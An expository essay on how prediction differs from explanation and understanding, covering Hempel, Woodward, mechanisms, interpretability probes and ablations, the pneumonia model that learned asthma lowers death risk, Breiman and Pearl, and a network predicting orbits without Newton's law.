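# Prediction, explanation and understanding in learned models

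## Predicting, explaining and understanding

A barometer measures air pressure. When the reading falls quickly, a storm often follows, so a person can use a barometer to predict bad weather without knowing any meteorology. The drop in pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm. The reading itself does not cause the storm, so tampering with the dial will neither start a storm nor prevent one, as the philosopher Jim Woodward (1997) points out in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*.

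Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about how predicting an event differs from explaining it. Machine-learning models, which are programs that get their behaviour from fitting to data rather than from rules a programmer writes, are a new kind of case for this debate. They now predict many things well, but the people who build them often cannot say why the predictions hold. Whether that matters, and for which purposes, depends on what an explanation adds to a good prediction.

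Watching the needle differs from moving it. In an invented example, the pressure drops on 20 days in 100. On those days the needle falls with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.6. On the other 80 days each has a probability of 0.05. Among days with the same pressure, the needle and the storm are independent. The needle then falls on 22 days in 100, storms come on 16, and both happen on 11. A storm comes on half of the days when the needle falls, compared with 16 per cent of days overall, so watching the needle helps predict storms. If someone pushed the needle down by hand every morning, the chance of a storm would stay at 16 per cent.

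The jump from 16 to 50 per cent is a statistical association, which means that knowing one quantity helps to predict the other, whether or not either affects the other. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means setting a quantity from outside instead of observing its value. A causal effect is the difference that an intervention makes to the outcome, and here the needle has none. A mechanism is the way a cause brings about its effect. Doctors often know a treatment's effect without knowing its mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery but leave its mechanism of action unknown.

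### Hempel's symmetry and the flagpole

In the middle of the twentieth century the leading theory of explanation left very little room between explaining and predicting. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, began with a thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises. It drops because the heat reaches the glass tube first, and the tube expands and gives the mercury more room; when the heat gets through to the mercury, the mercury expands far more than the glass did. Hempel and Oppenheim treated this account as a deductive argument. Some premises, C, state particular conditions (the tube is glass, it holds mercury, it is in hot water). Others, L, state general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. The conclusion, E, describes the event:

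C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ, therefore E

They set four conditions for an explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. At least one premise must be a general law that the deduction needs. The premises must be testable by experiment or observation, and they must be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") or the covering-law model.

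The four conditions don't specify whether E has already happened, so Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that prediction has the same logical form as explanation. The difference, they wrote, is pragmatic. In explanation we know E and supply the premises afterwards, while in prediction we have the premises and derive E in advance. Suchting's *Deductive Explanation and Prediction Revisited* divides this symmetry thesis into two claims, that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that any adequate predictive argument could serve as an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim used the first claim as a standard for explanations. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" doesn't meet it, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. They also thought explanation was valuable because it lets us anticipate events and to some extent control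 them.

The second half matters more for learned models. A statistical predictor does not meet Hempel's conditions as it stands, because it need not contain a law. But if the second half were right, a good predictor would only have to be lawful and true to count as an explanation.

The best-known counterexample involves a flagpole. Frisch's *Causal Explanation in Physics* credits it to Sylvain Bromberger. A pole of height h stands in sunlight, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. For a 10-metre pole and a sun at 45 degrees, the shadow is 10 metres long, and the derivation explains why. The same equation also gives h = s tan θ, so someone who measures the shadow can deduce the pole's height from true premises and the same law, satisfying all four conditions. This is a good way to find the pole's height, but the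 length of the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

A sound deduction can also rest on irrelevant premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives an example from Wesley Salmon: all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant; John Jones is a man who takes them regularly; therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. The deduction is sound, but it doesn't explain why Jones fails to get pregnant. Salmon concluded that to explain an outcome we must cite its causes. The pills made no difference to whether Jones got pregnant, just as the shadow does not cause the height of the pole.

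Critics also attacked the first half of the symmetry thesis. Michael Scriven argued that someone who says the impact of his knee on the desk caused the inkwell to tip over has explained the spill without citing a law. Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" tacitly claims that some law connects the two events. This reply may save the first half of the thesis, but it doesn't help the second, because no unstated law would make the shadow explain the pole's height.

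Hempel left causes out because he did not want to base explanation on a notion that he thought itself needed analysis. Salmon at first shared this concern and tried to define explanation using probabilities instead. On his 1971 statistical relevance model, a factor helps to explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability within the population in question. The pills therefore don't help to explain why a man doesn't become pregnant, since his probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them. But probabilities alone do not determine which causes are at work. If air pressure affects both the barometer needle and the storm, then the needle's position and the storm are correlated, but the correlation vanishes among days with the same pressure. The same pattern would appear if the needle changed the pressure and the pressure then caused the storm. No number of records of the three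 quantities can by themselves distinguish these arrangements, but moving the needle by hand and checking whether the pressure changes can.

Most philosophers gave up Hempel's idea that explaining an event means showing that we should have expected it, though some kept it and looked for a further condition to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports a broad consensus that the covering-law model misdescribes how scientists construct and judge explanations. The barometer example is one of the standard reasons for this view.

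### Woodward's what-if questions

Woodward keeps the deductions of physics and gives a different reason for valuing them. His example is the electric field around a long straight wire with charge spread evenly along it. A physicist divides the wire into small segments, applies Coulomb's law to each, and adds up the contributions:

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

Here λ is the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire, and ε₀ a constant. For Hempel, this explains the field because the field follows from a law. For Woodward, it explains the field because the same reasoning shows how the field would differ if the wire had more charge, were coiled up, or were replaced with a sphere. It also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. Someone who has the explanation can answer a range of questions of the form "what if things had been different?", and Woodward takes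 this ability to be necessary and sufficient for explaining something.

The barometer is an awkward case for any such view because, in an ordinary sense, there would have been no storm had the needle stayed up. Woodward therefore restricts the what-ifs to interventions. To test the effect of a quantity X on Y, an intervention on X must meet three conditions. It must be wholly responsible for the change in X. It must affect Y, if at all, only through X, without changing the links between Y and its other causes. And it must not be correlated with those other causes. Moving the needle by hand meets these conditions, but a drop in pressure doesn't, because it affects the storm other than through the needle. The definition doesn't mention people, so a natural process can count as an intervention, and the moon can explain the tides even though nobody can move it.

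The definition uses the word "cause", so it cannot explain causation in non-causal terms. Woodward concedes this but denies that the definition is viciously circular. To find out whether X causes Y, an experimenter must know something about the process that changes X and about the other causes of Y, but she need not already know whether X causes Y.

An equation can be used to answer what-if questions only if it still holds when someone intervenes. Woodward calls this property invariance. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it would become false if someone put a penny in the pocket. Hooke's law for a spring, F = −kX, holds over a moderate range of extensions and fails when the spring stretches too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range but fails where the effects of general relativity become important. Invariance therefore comes in degrees, and a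 rule can explain things without being a law of nature.

Woodward applies the idea to regression, the part of his paper closest to machine learning. A researcher measures the heights of plants, Y, and the amounts of fertiliser, X₁, and water, X₂, that they received, and fits Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + U, where U is an error term. The equation can be read as a summary of a pattern in the measurements, or as a causal claim about what will happen to the plants if a gardener changes the fertiliser. It can fit the data equally well on both readings.

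Some metaphysicians criticize Woodward's account and want to know what makes the what-if statements true. He answers that a deeper scientific theory is enough to ground them. Franklin-Hall and Weslake object that his account seems to always make the finest description the best explanation, because a description at the finest level of detail will always answer more what-if questions than a coarser one. If some changes make no sense as interventions (nobody can intervene on a truth of arithmetic), then what-if reasoning about them gives at most a non-causal explanation. Frisch reads Woodward's later work as leaving room for non-causal explanations.

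### Mechanisms

A person may know what effect an intervention would have without knowing how it produces that effect. Much of biology is about how effects are produced. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities whose organisation regularly produces a change from some starting condition to some finishing condition. When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors and so depolarise the second cell. The molecules and receptors are entities, while diffusing and binding are activities. The organisation matters because the cells have to be close together for the molecules to diffuse from one to the other. If a biologist writes the mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and her explanation is incomplete if she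 cannot say what that activity is.

The mechanist and interventionist accounts fit together more easily than either fits with Hempel's. Carl Craver borrows from Woodward to say what it is for one component to act on another. The accounts differ in what they require of an explanation. "The balloon expanded because someone heated it" is an interventionist explanation because it names a cause and supports claims about what would happen if the heating changed. A mechanistic explanation describes what happens inside the balloon, where the gas molecules move faster and strike the walls harder. Craver and David Kaplan call a model phenomenal if it describes what goes into a mechanism and what comes out but omits the relevant causal structure in between. Many successful predictors are phenomenal models of what they predict.

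Mechanists disagree about how much of a system's inner workings an explanation has to include. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse included channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but left out the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them. Craver calls the model a mechanism sketch and considers it deficient as an explanation because of this omission. Batterman, Rice and others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not weaken it.

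### Knowing why and understanding why

Someone can have a correct explanation without understanding it. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, adapts a case from Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find their house burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and she tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. She is a reliable source, so he now seems to know the cause. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, and Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why the house burned down. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, makes the general point that understanding requires grasping an explanation, not just possessing it.

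Some philosophers think that grasping adds an ability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Grimm prefers to say that understanding is knowledge of causes, provided we don't think of such knowledge as assent to a sentence. He compares it with arithmetic, where a person who learns from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows a necessary truth but does not see that the sum could not have been otherwise. Kareem Khalifa thinks the abilities are ordinary ones that scientists use whenever they test one explanation against another. The three positions differ in substance, but they all make it reasonable to test a person's understanding by giving her a case that nobody has described to her and asking what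 would happen.

The feeling of understanding is a much worse guide. Henk de Regt argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has described how often people wrongly believe they know how pedals drive a bicycle or how a helicopter gets its lift.

### What explanation is supposed to be good for

Five benefits come up again and again in this literature, and they can be checked against particular models.

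- Explanation guides action. A falling needle is enough for someone deciding whether to take in the washing, and statisticians of what one might call the prediction-first school reply that many real decisions are like that one. Anybody who wants to change an outcome has to know what it depends on.
- Explanation carries over to new conditions. Take a barometer up a mountain and the needle falls in fine weather, because the air is thinner higher up. A forecaster who has only the association from sea level will expect a storm. The mountain is out of distribution for her, meaning that conditions there differ from those in which she collected her data. A forecaster who knows what moves the needle can correct for the height.
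- Explanation shows when to distrust a prediction. An engineer who knows why a spring resists stretching has some idea of where Hooke's law will stop holding, and can get it before the spring breaks.
- Explanation yields new knowledge. The reasoning that gives the field of a wire also gives the field of a sphere, and a gap in a mechanism gives a biologist something to look for.
- People want explanation for its own sake. Pritchard imagines someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides; he expects her to go on asking questions until she sees how. Wayne Riggs holds that any understanding, even of a trivial subject, adds to the epistemic value of a life. Others find this too generous, since it takes no great insight to understand that the tumble-dryer has stopped because it is unplugged.

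The first four are partly empirical claims, since a model that explains nothing might provide the same benefit and a correct explanation might not.

### Neural networks, probes and ablations

Most of the models that raise these questions today are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For a network that forecasts storms, the input might be the day's barometer reading, humidity and wind speed, and the output a probability. Between input and output lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds them up together with a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the total:

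a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

One common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, a, is the unit's activation, which goes to the next layer. Activations differ from one input to the next, but the weights are fixed once training ends.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The training program runs the network on a past day for which the records show whether a storm came, and a formula called the loss measures how far off the prediction was. The program then uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and adjusts the weight accordingly. It repeats this over a great many examples. Nobody writes in a rule about air pressure. The procedure favours whatever lowers the loss on the training data, and using the needle's position lowers it whether or not needles cause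 storms. If all the records come from sea level, many rules will fit them equally well. Which rule the network follows on a mountain depends on its inductive bias, the kind of pattern a learning system tends to extrapolate when several fit the data.

Biologists have to work to discover the parts of a cell, but the builders of a network have every weight on file and can replay any calculation step by step. In one sense, they have a complete description of the mechanism. They can use it to answer every what-if question about the network's output by brute calculation, but a reader may come away from its billions of numbers understanding nothing, so the worry that Franklin-Hall and Weslake raised against Woodward becomes a practical one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do better by explaining a trained network's behaviour through its internal computations, at a scale that people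 can follow. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted mixture of many units, rather than to a single unit. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network actually computes, which a plausible explanation may fail to do even if it fits the outputs.

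One common technique is the probe, a simple model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to estimate a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To find out whether the storm network represents altitude, they would run it on records from weather stations at known altitudes and save the activations of one layer. They would then train a probe to estimate altitude from those activations and test it on stations left out of training. If the estimates are accurate, the layer contains information about altitude. But this shows only an association between activations and altitude, and the network may not use that information in its forecast.

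To test whether a network uses one of its parts, researchers can ablate it, which means removing or overwriting it, and see how the network's behaviour changes. They may set an activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it took on some other input. If the forecasts get worse when they erase the altitude direction, that is evidence that the network relied on it. If the forecasts stay the same, either the network did not rely on it or the same information reaches the output by a second path. Ablations are interventions, and they can go wrong in the way one would expect from Woodward's definition. A crude ablation disturbs other things along with its target and can push later layers into states that never arose in training, so researchers learn little from the damage about what the part normally does.

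Probes and ablations serve understanding of a model, which means grasping how it works. Understanding with a model means using it to grasp something about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related distinction, drawn by John Greco, between the object of understanding and its vehicle. A visitor with a map of Midtown Manhattan normally uses it as a vehicle for understanding the streets, but she could make the map her object and study its colours and typefaces. A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. An instrument maker may know every spring in a barometer and nothing about storms, while a meteorologist may learn a good deal about storms from a barometer she has never opened. It is disputed whether a network can be a vehicle in the same way when nobody has managed to work out what happens inside it. Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*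 (2026) recounts Emily Sullivan's view that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting what the model relies on to the phenomenon that scientists use it to study.

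## A hospital model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists, many of them in Pittsburgh, tried to work out which patients with pneumonia could safely stay out of hospital. About 11 per cent of the patients in their main data set died. Some of the survivors would probably have done just as well at home on antibiotic tablets, in more comfort and for much less money. The researchers planned to train models on past patients to estimate each new patient's probability of death. Doctors could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the rest at home.

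One of the models linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying. The link held for the patients in the data, but a hospital that acted on it could have caused deaths.

### The records and the rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, using the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. The records gave 46 facts about each patient from around the time of admission, such as age, heart rate, blood chemistry and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each model picked out a given share of the patients as likely survivors, and the researchers counted how many of those died. For shares from 10 to 60 per cent, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage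 point of each other.

The story of the asthma rule comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana had been on the 1990s team. The paper compares models by their AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one data set, the paper reports, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the network scored only about 0.02 higher.

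The larger gap probably overstates the network's advantage. It matches the results that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) reported in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. They studied a different set of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. Their logistic regression scored 0.774 after training on 1,601 patients but 0.828 after training on 1,200 of them, and they suggested that their way of selecting variables might have lowered the score in the larger run.

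One of the less accurate methods produced lists of if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example that predicts high risk if the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 60. According to Caruana and colleagues, the same method also produced the rule "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)". Neither of the two 1990s papers includes this rule, but Caruana's team found the same pattern when they trained a new model on the 14,199 records twenty years later.

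The model learned this pattern because doctors usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without that care, they would have been at much higher risk.

The researchers did not look inside the neural network for the asthma rule, but reasoned that it must have learned the rule because a less accurate rule learner had picked it up from similar records. They knew several ways to repair this, such as removing the asthma patients from the training data, but worried more about patterns they had not thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and the network might then advise sending them home. So the team decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression. That model had made the same mistake about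 asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight by hand.

Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem. Ambrosino and colleagues aimed to keep the death rate among patients labelled low-risk to about 1 per cent or less. One of their sets of rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those died, which met the target. But the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and got the same care, so a model that underrated the danger of asthma would have done well on them.

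### What would happen at home

Some invented numbers illustrate the harm the mistake could do. Suppose that every pneumonia patient with asthma gets intensive care and 5 per cent of them die, while all the other patients get usual care and 11 per cent die. With usual care, 20 per cent of the asthma patients would have died.

A model trained on these records will correctly put the risk for asthma patients at 5 per cent, well below the risk for everyone else. If a hospital uses the model to send 1,000 asthma patients home, and we assume for simplicity that they do as well there as they would have done on usual care, the hospital will expect 50 deaths. Instead, 200 patients will die, 150 of them because they were sent home.

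In probability notation the vertical bar means "given that". The model estimates P(death | asthma), the share of deaths among the asthma patients on record. The hospital needs to know what would happen if it set the care itself, which statisticians write with the word "do":

P(death | asthma, do(usual care)) − P(death | asthma) = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15

The do marks an intervention in Woodward's sense.

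The 150 deaths come from a problem called confounding. A confounder affects both a supposed cause and its outcome, as air pressure affects both the barometer needle and the storm. Here asthma affects both the care that patients get and their chance of dying. In the invented records, 5 per cent of patients die in intensive care and 11 per cent on usual care, a gap of 6 points. But intensive care actually lowers an asthma patient's risk of death by 15 points.

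Better data could have fixed this by including some asthma patients who received usual care for reasons unrelated to how ill they were. Their death rate would be a fair estimate of the missing 20 per cent. But the example has no such patients, and a million more records from the same hospitals would not include any.

The real researchers knew their data had a similar gap. All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so nobody could observe how any of them would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore stated the assumption in 1997 that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. They pointed out that the ideal test, sending patients home or to hospital at random, would be unethical because some very ill people would end up at home. The assumption is reasonable for many patients with mild pneumonia, but it fails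 for asthma patients because hospital treatment was the reason for their low death rate.

The 2005 study included people who had been treated at home, but it also relied on the assumption. Its network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, and Cooper and colleagues estimated that following such advice across American emergency departments would save about 1.5 billion dollars a year. Of those 394 patients, 132 had been in hospital, and the researchers said they did not know how those patients would have fared at home.

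Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do-notation, sorts questions like these into three levels: association (how often do pneumonia patients with asthma die?), intervention (how many would die if the hospital sent them home?) and counterfactuals. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to particular people if things had gone differently, such as whether a woman with asthma who survived pneumonia in intensive care would have died on usual care.

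A perfect trial would not fully answer the last question, because the same two death rates are consistent with different answers. Suppose a trial had confirmed the invented death rates of 5 per cent in intensive care and 20 per cent on usual care. If intensive care never kills anyone who would have lived on usual care, it saves 15 patients in every 100, and the chance that this survivor is one of them is 15/95, or about 16 per cent. If instead the 5 who die in intensive care would all have lived on usual care, intensive care saves 20 and kills 5, and her chance is 20/95, or about 21 per cent.

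In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"* (2020), Pearl gives the general rule that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. To predict the effect of a policy, a researcher needs either experimental data or assumptions about what an experiment would show. Pearl was replying to the statistician Ying Nian Wu, who had written to him that a causal model is also a predictive model, but for cases from a different distribution than the training data. That description fits the asthma patients at home, who are out of distribution for a model trained on hospital care. Pearl answered that calling everything prediction hides where the information about the new distribution is supposed to come from, which is what a researcher most needs to know.

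### When a forecast is enough

The statistician Leo Breiman, who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, made a strong case for worrying less about causes in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He divided statisticians into two cultures. The first, which he put at 98 per cent of the profession, assumes that some simple equation produced the data, estimates its terms and draws conclusions about nature. The second treats nature as a black box and looks for any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman thought the first culture was misleading itself, because its conclusions describe the equation and may be wrong about nature if the equation represents it poorly. Predictive accuracy at least gives a way to check. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why.

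The second culture also had some impressive theory. Vladimir Vapnik showed that it is possible to limit a classifier's expected error without knowing anything about the process behind the data. Breiman quotes one such result, for a method that separates two classes by drawing the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training cases. Those nearest cases are called support vectors, and for N training cases

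expected error ≤ expected number of support vectors / (N − 1)

With 10,001 training cases and an average of 200 support vectors, the expected error is at most 2 per cent, whatever process produced the data. This guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. A hospital that starts sending asthma patients home changes that distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies.

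Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) adds that the true model may not be the best predictor. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three parts: noise that no model can remove, the square of the model's bias, and the variance from estimating the model on a limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants to remove the bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total. When the data are few and noisy, leaving out a real cause with a small effect may reduce the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

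But which decisions need only a forecast? Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), compare someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella with someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. Let π be the payoff, a the action and y the outcome, here rain. A change in the action changes the payoff in two ways:

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂y)(dy/da)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which for an umbrella depends on whether it will rain, so a forecast is useful. The second term is the value of changing the outcome, and it requires the causal effect dy/da. This term is zero for umbrellas because they have no effect on rain, but it is the only reason to do a rain dance. One of the paper's medical examples is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so a patient who is likely to die of something else within the year has little to gain from the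 operation, and a good forecast of death can help doctors decide who should have it.

One of Breiman's projects involved both kinds of decision. In the 1970s he tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead from more than 450 weather measurements. The project failed because it raised too many false alarms. On the worst days, officials kept children off playgrounds and told government workers not to drive to work. Keeping children indoors doesn't affect ozone levels, so a forecast is enough to decide when to do it. But car exhaust was the main source of the ozone, so estimating how much a driving ban would reduce it requires knowing the effect of traffic.

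The pneumonia project also needed the second term, because where a patient is treated affects whether she dies. A hospital could still use the same model's forecasts as they are to estimate how many intensive-care beds it will need next month, and a doctor could use them to tell a family what usually happens to patients like their father under the care he is getting. The argument for prediction applies to decisions that don't affect the predicted outcome, as long as conditions stay close to those in the data. It also applies to decisions whose effect on the outcome is already known from another source.

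Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), defends opaque models by arguing that much of medicine is already opaque. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Theories about disease mechanisms have often been wrong, so London would rather have a carefully tested model than a plausible explanation. He is right that doctors can use a treatment without knowing its mechanism. But trials have shown what happens when patients take lithium, and nobody had comparable evidence about the effect of sending asthma patients with pneumonia home.

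A randomized trial can measure the effect of using a model without explaining how the model works. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed giving a prediction tool to some doctors at random, withholding it from others, and comparing how their patients did. This would test the policy of using the tool, including whatever doctors do when they disagree with it. The 2005 paper cites a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. That is good evidence for that model as those doctors used it. A trial of the neural network would not have reassured the team, because they were worried that the network could harm patients in the trial.

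### Reading the asthma term

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a type of model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones and still readable. It is called a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. For the pneumonia patients it has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood urea nitrogen) + f₄(cancer) + … + f₁,₄(age, cancer) + …

The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and β₀ sets the average risk. Each f is a curve of almost any shape that the training program fits to the data. Because the model only adds the curves together, a doctor can read each one as a graph and see what it contributes. A few terms combine two facts about the patient and appear as coloured maps. The pneumonia model had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method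 that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

Anyone who knew about pneumonia could see that the graph for asthma sloped the wrong way, and it was easy to fix. In an invented example, a patient's predicted risk is 10 per cent without the asthma term, which subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds and so lowers the prediction to about 6 per cent. Deleting the term returns the prediction to 10 per cent, and changing it to +0.5 raises it to about 15 per cent. A doctor cannot determine from the training data which change to make, so she has to rely on knowledge from outside the data, as Pearl's rule would lead one to expect.

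The model had other suspicious terms that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier or more aggressive care. This is the best evidence for readable models, because the original worry was about unknown errors of this kind. In a talk, Caruana (2017) said that a hypothetical medical model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

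Cynthia Rudin goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that when the inputs are meaningful measurements, as in most medical records, a carefully built readable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one, though many people assume it must be less accurate. She also objects to the common practice of building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the simpler model sometimes disagrees with the opaque one, the explanation is not faithful, and if the two always agreed, the opaque model would be unnecessary. The pneumonia results fit her view well. Her argument is weaker for images or sound, where a single pixel or sample means very little by itself.

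Part of Rudin's optimism comes from an observation by Breiman. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty, and often many of the resulting equations predict almost equally well. Rudin infers that with so many good models, some are likely to be readable. But Breiman had also noticed that these equations lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. A researcher who finds a readable model therefore learns how that model works, but not which conclusion is true.

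Reading a model does not by itself reveal causes, as Caruana and colleagues acknowledge about their own graphs. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might come from retirement and a change of insurance, from some other variable that goes along with age, or from chance. Removing one variable and retraining the model would change the curves for related variables. Deleting asthma from the data, for instance, might only shift some of its false benefit to wheezing. Biomarkers that researchers find by interpreting a model also may not be causes.

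Doctors noticed the asthma term because it contradicted what they knew. The cancer term raised the predicted risk, as they expected, so it did not concern them. But the same kind of fitting produced both graphs, and neither shows whether a term reflects a cause or a side effect of how hospitals treat people. Reading the model is therefore a good way to catch surprising mistakes, but a confounded term that agreed with medical opinion would probably go unnoticed.

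Pearl would have researchers first use a causal model to decide which quantities to estimate and how to remove the bias. He thinks they can then safely leave the estimating to an algorithm that nobody can read. On this view, the pneumonia team's network was unsafe because they used it to estimate P(death | asthma) when they needed the version with Pearl's do-operator, and a readable model would have given the same wrong answer. This seems right about the error they found, but it helps less with errors they had not thought of, since someone has to suspect that pregnant women get special treatment before adding that treatment to a causal model.

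The issue has become more pressing as prediction has spread through medical research. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) examined 4.9 million papers that mention machine-learning techniques. Since about 2015, they found, deep learning has grown faster than the health literature as a whole, while linear and logistic regression have grown at about the same rate or more slowly. They count logistic regression as a tool for explaining rather than predicting. This is a rough way to sort papers, since the pneumonia team used logistic regression to predict the risk of death, which their model wrongly treated asthma as lowering.

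Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes a related kind of error called a shortcut, where a model predicts accurately from features that have little to do with what it is meant to detect. His example is a network that sorts scans into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information left in the image by mistake. He argues that such errors are hard to anticipate because people often cannot describe what the network relies on in meaningful concepts. Testing the network on scans from another hospital, which would not have the same stray marks, might well expose the shortcut. The asthma pattern would have been harder to expose this way because it came from sensible medical care, and another hospital would probably have treated its asthma patients the same way.

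## A network that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

The hospital model went wrong because doctors had given the asthma patients special care. Planetary orbits are an easier test because no such intervention affects the data, physicists have known the law behind them for more than three centuries, and a computer can simulate as many as anyone needs. If training on prediction alone can teach a network the explanation as well as the pattern, it should do so with orbits.

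Astronomers went from pattern to explanation in the seventeenth century. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This let him predict positions very accurately, but he could not say why planets keep to ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

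where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to do Kepler's job and then checked whether it had picked up Newton's law on the way. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, but they found no sign of the law.

### What the force adds to the ellipse

Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius r around a star of mass M, and the star's mass suddenly doubles. The planet's position and speed are the same just after the change as just before it, with v² = GM/r. But the star now pulls twice as hard as a circle of that size requires, so the planet falls inward. Its energy per unit of mass is

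v²/2 − 2GM/r = GM/2r − 2GM/r = −3GM/2r

On an ellipse around a star of mass 2M, this energy equals −GM/a, where a is the semi-major axis, half the ellipse's longest diameter. So a = 2r/3. The planet starts at the far end of its new ellipse, where its distance from the star is a(1 + e). The eccentricity e is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long thin ellipse. The starting distance is r, so (2r/3)(1 + e) = r and e = 0.5. The period is proportional to √(a³/mass), so the new period is √((2/3)³/2), or about 0.385, times the old one. The earth's year would last 141 days, and its closest approach to the sun would be a third of its present distance.

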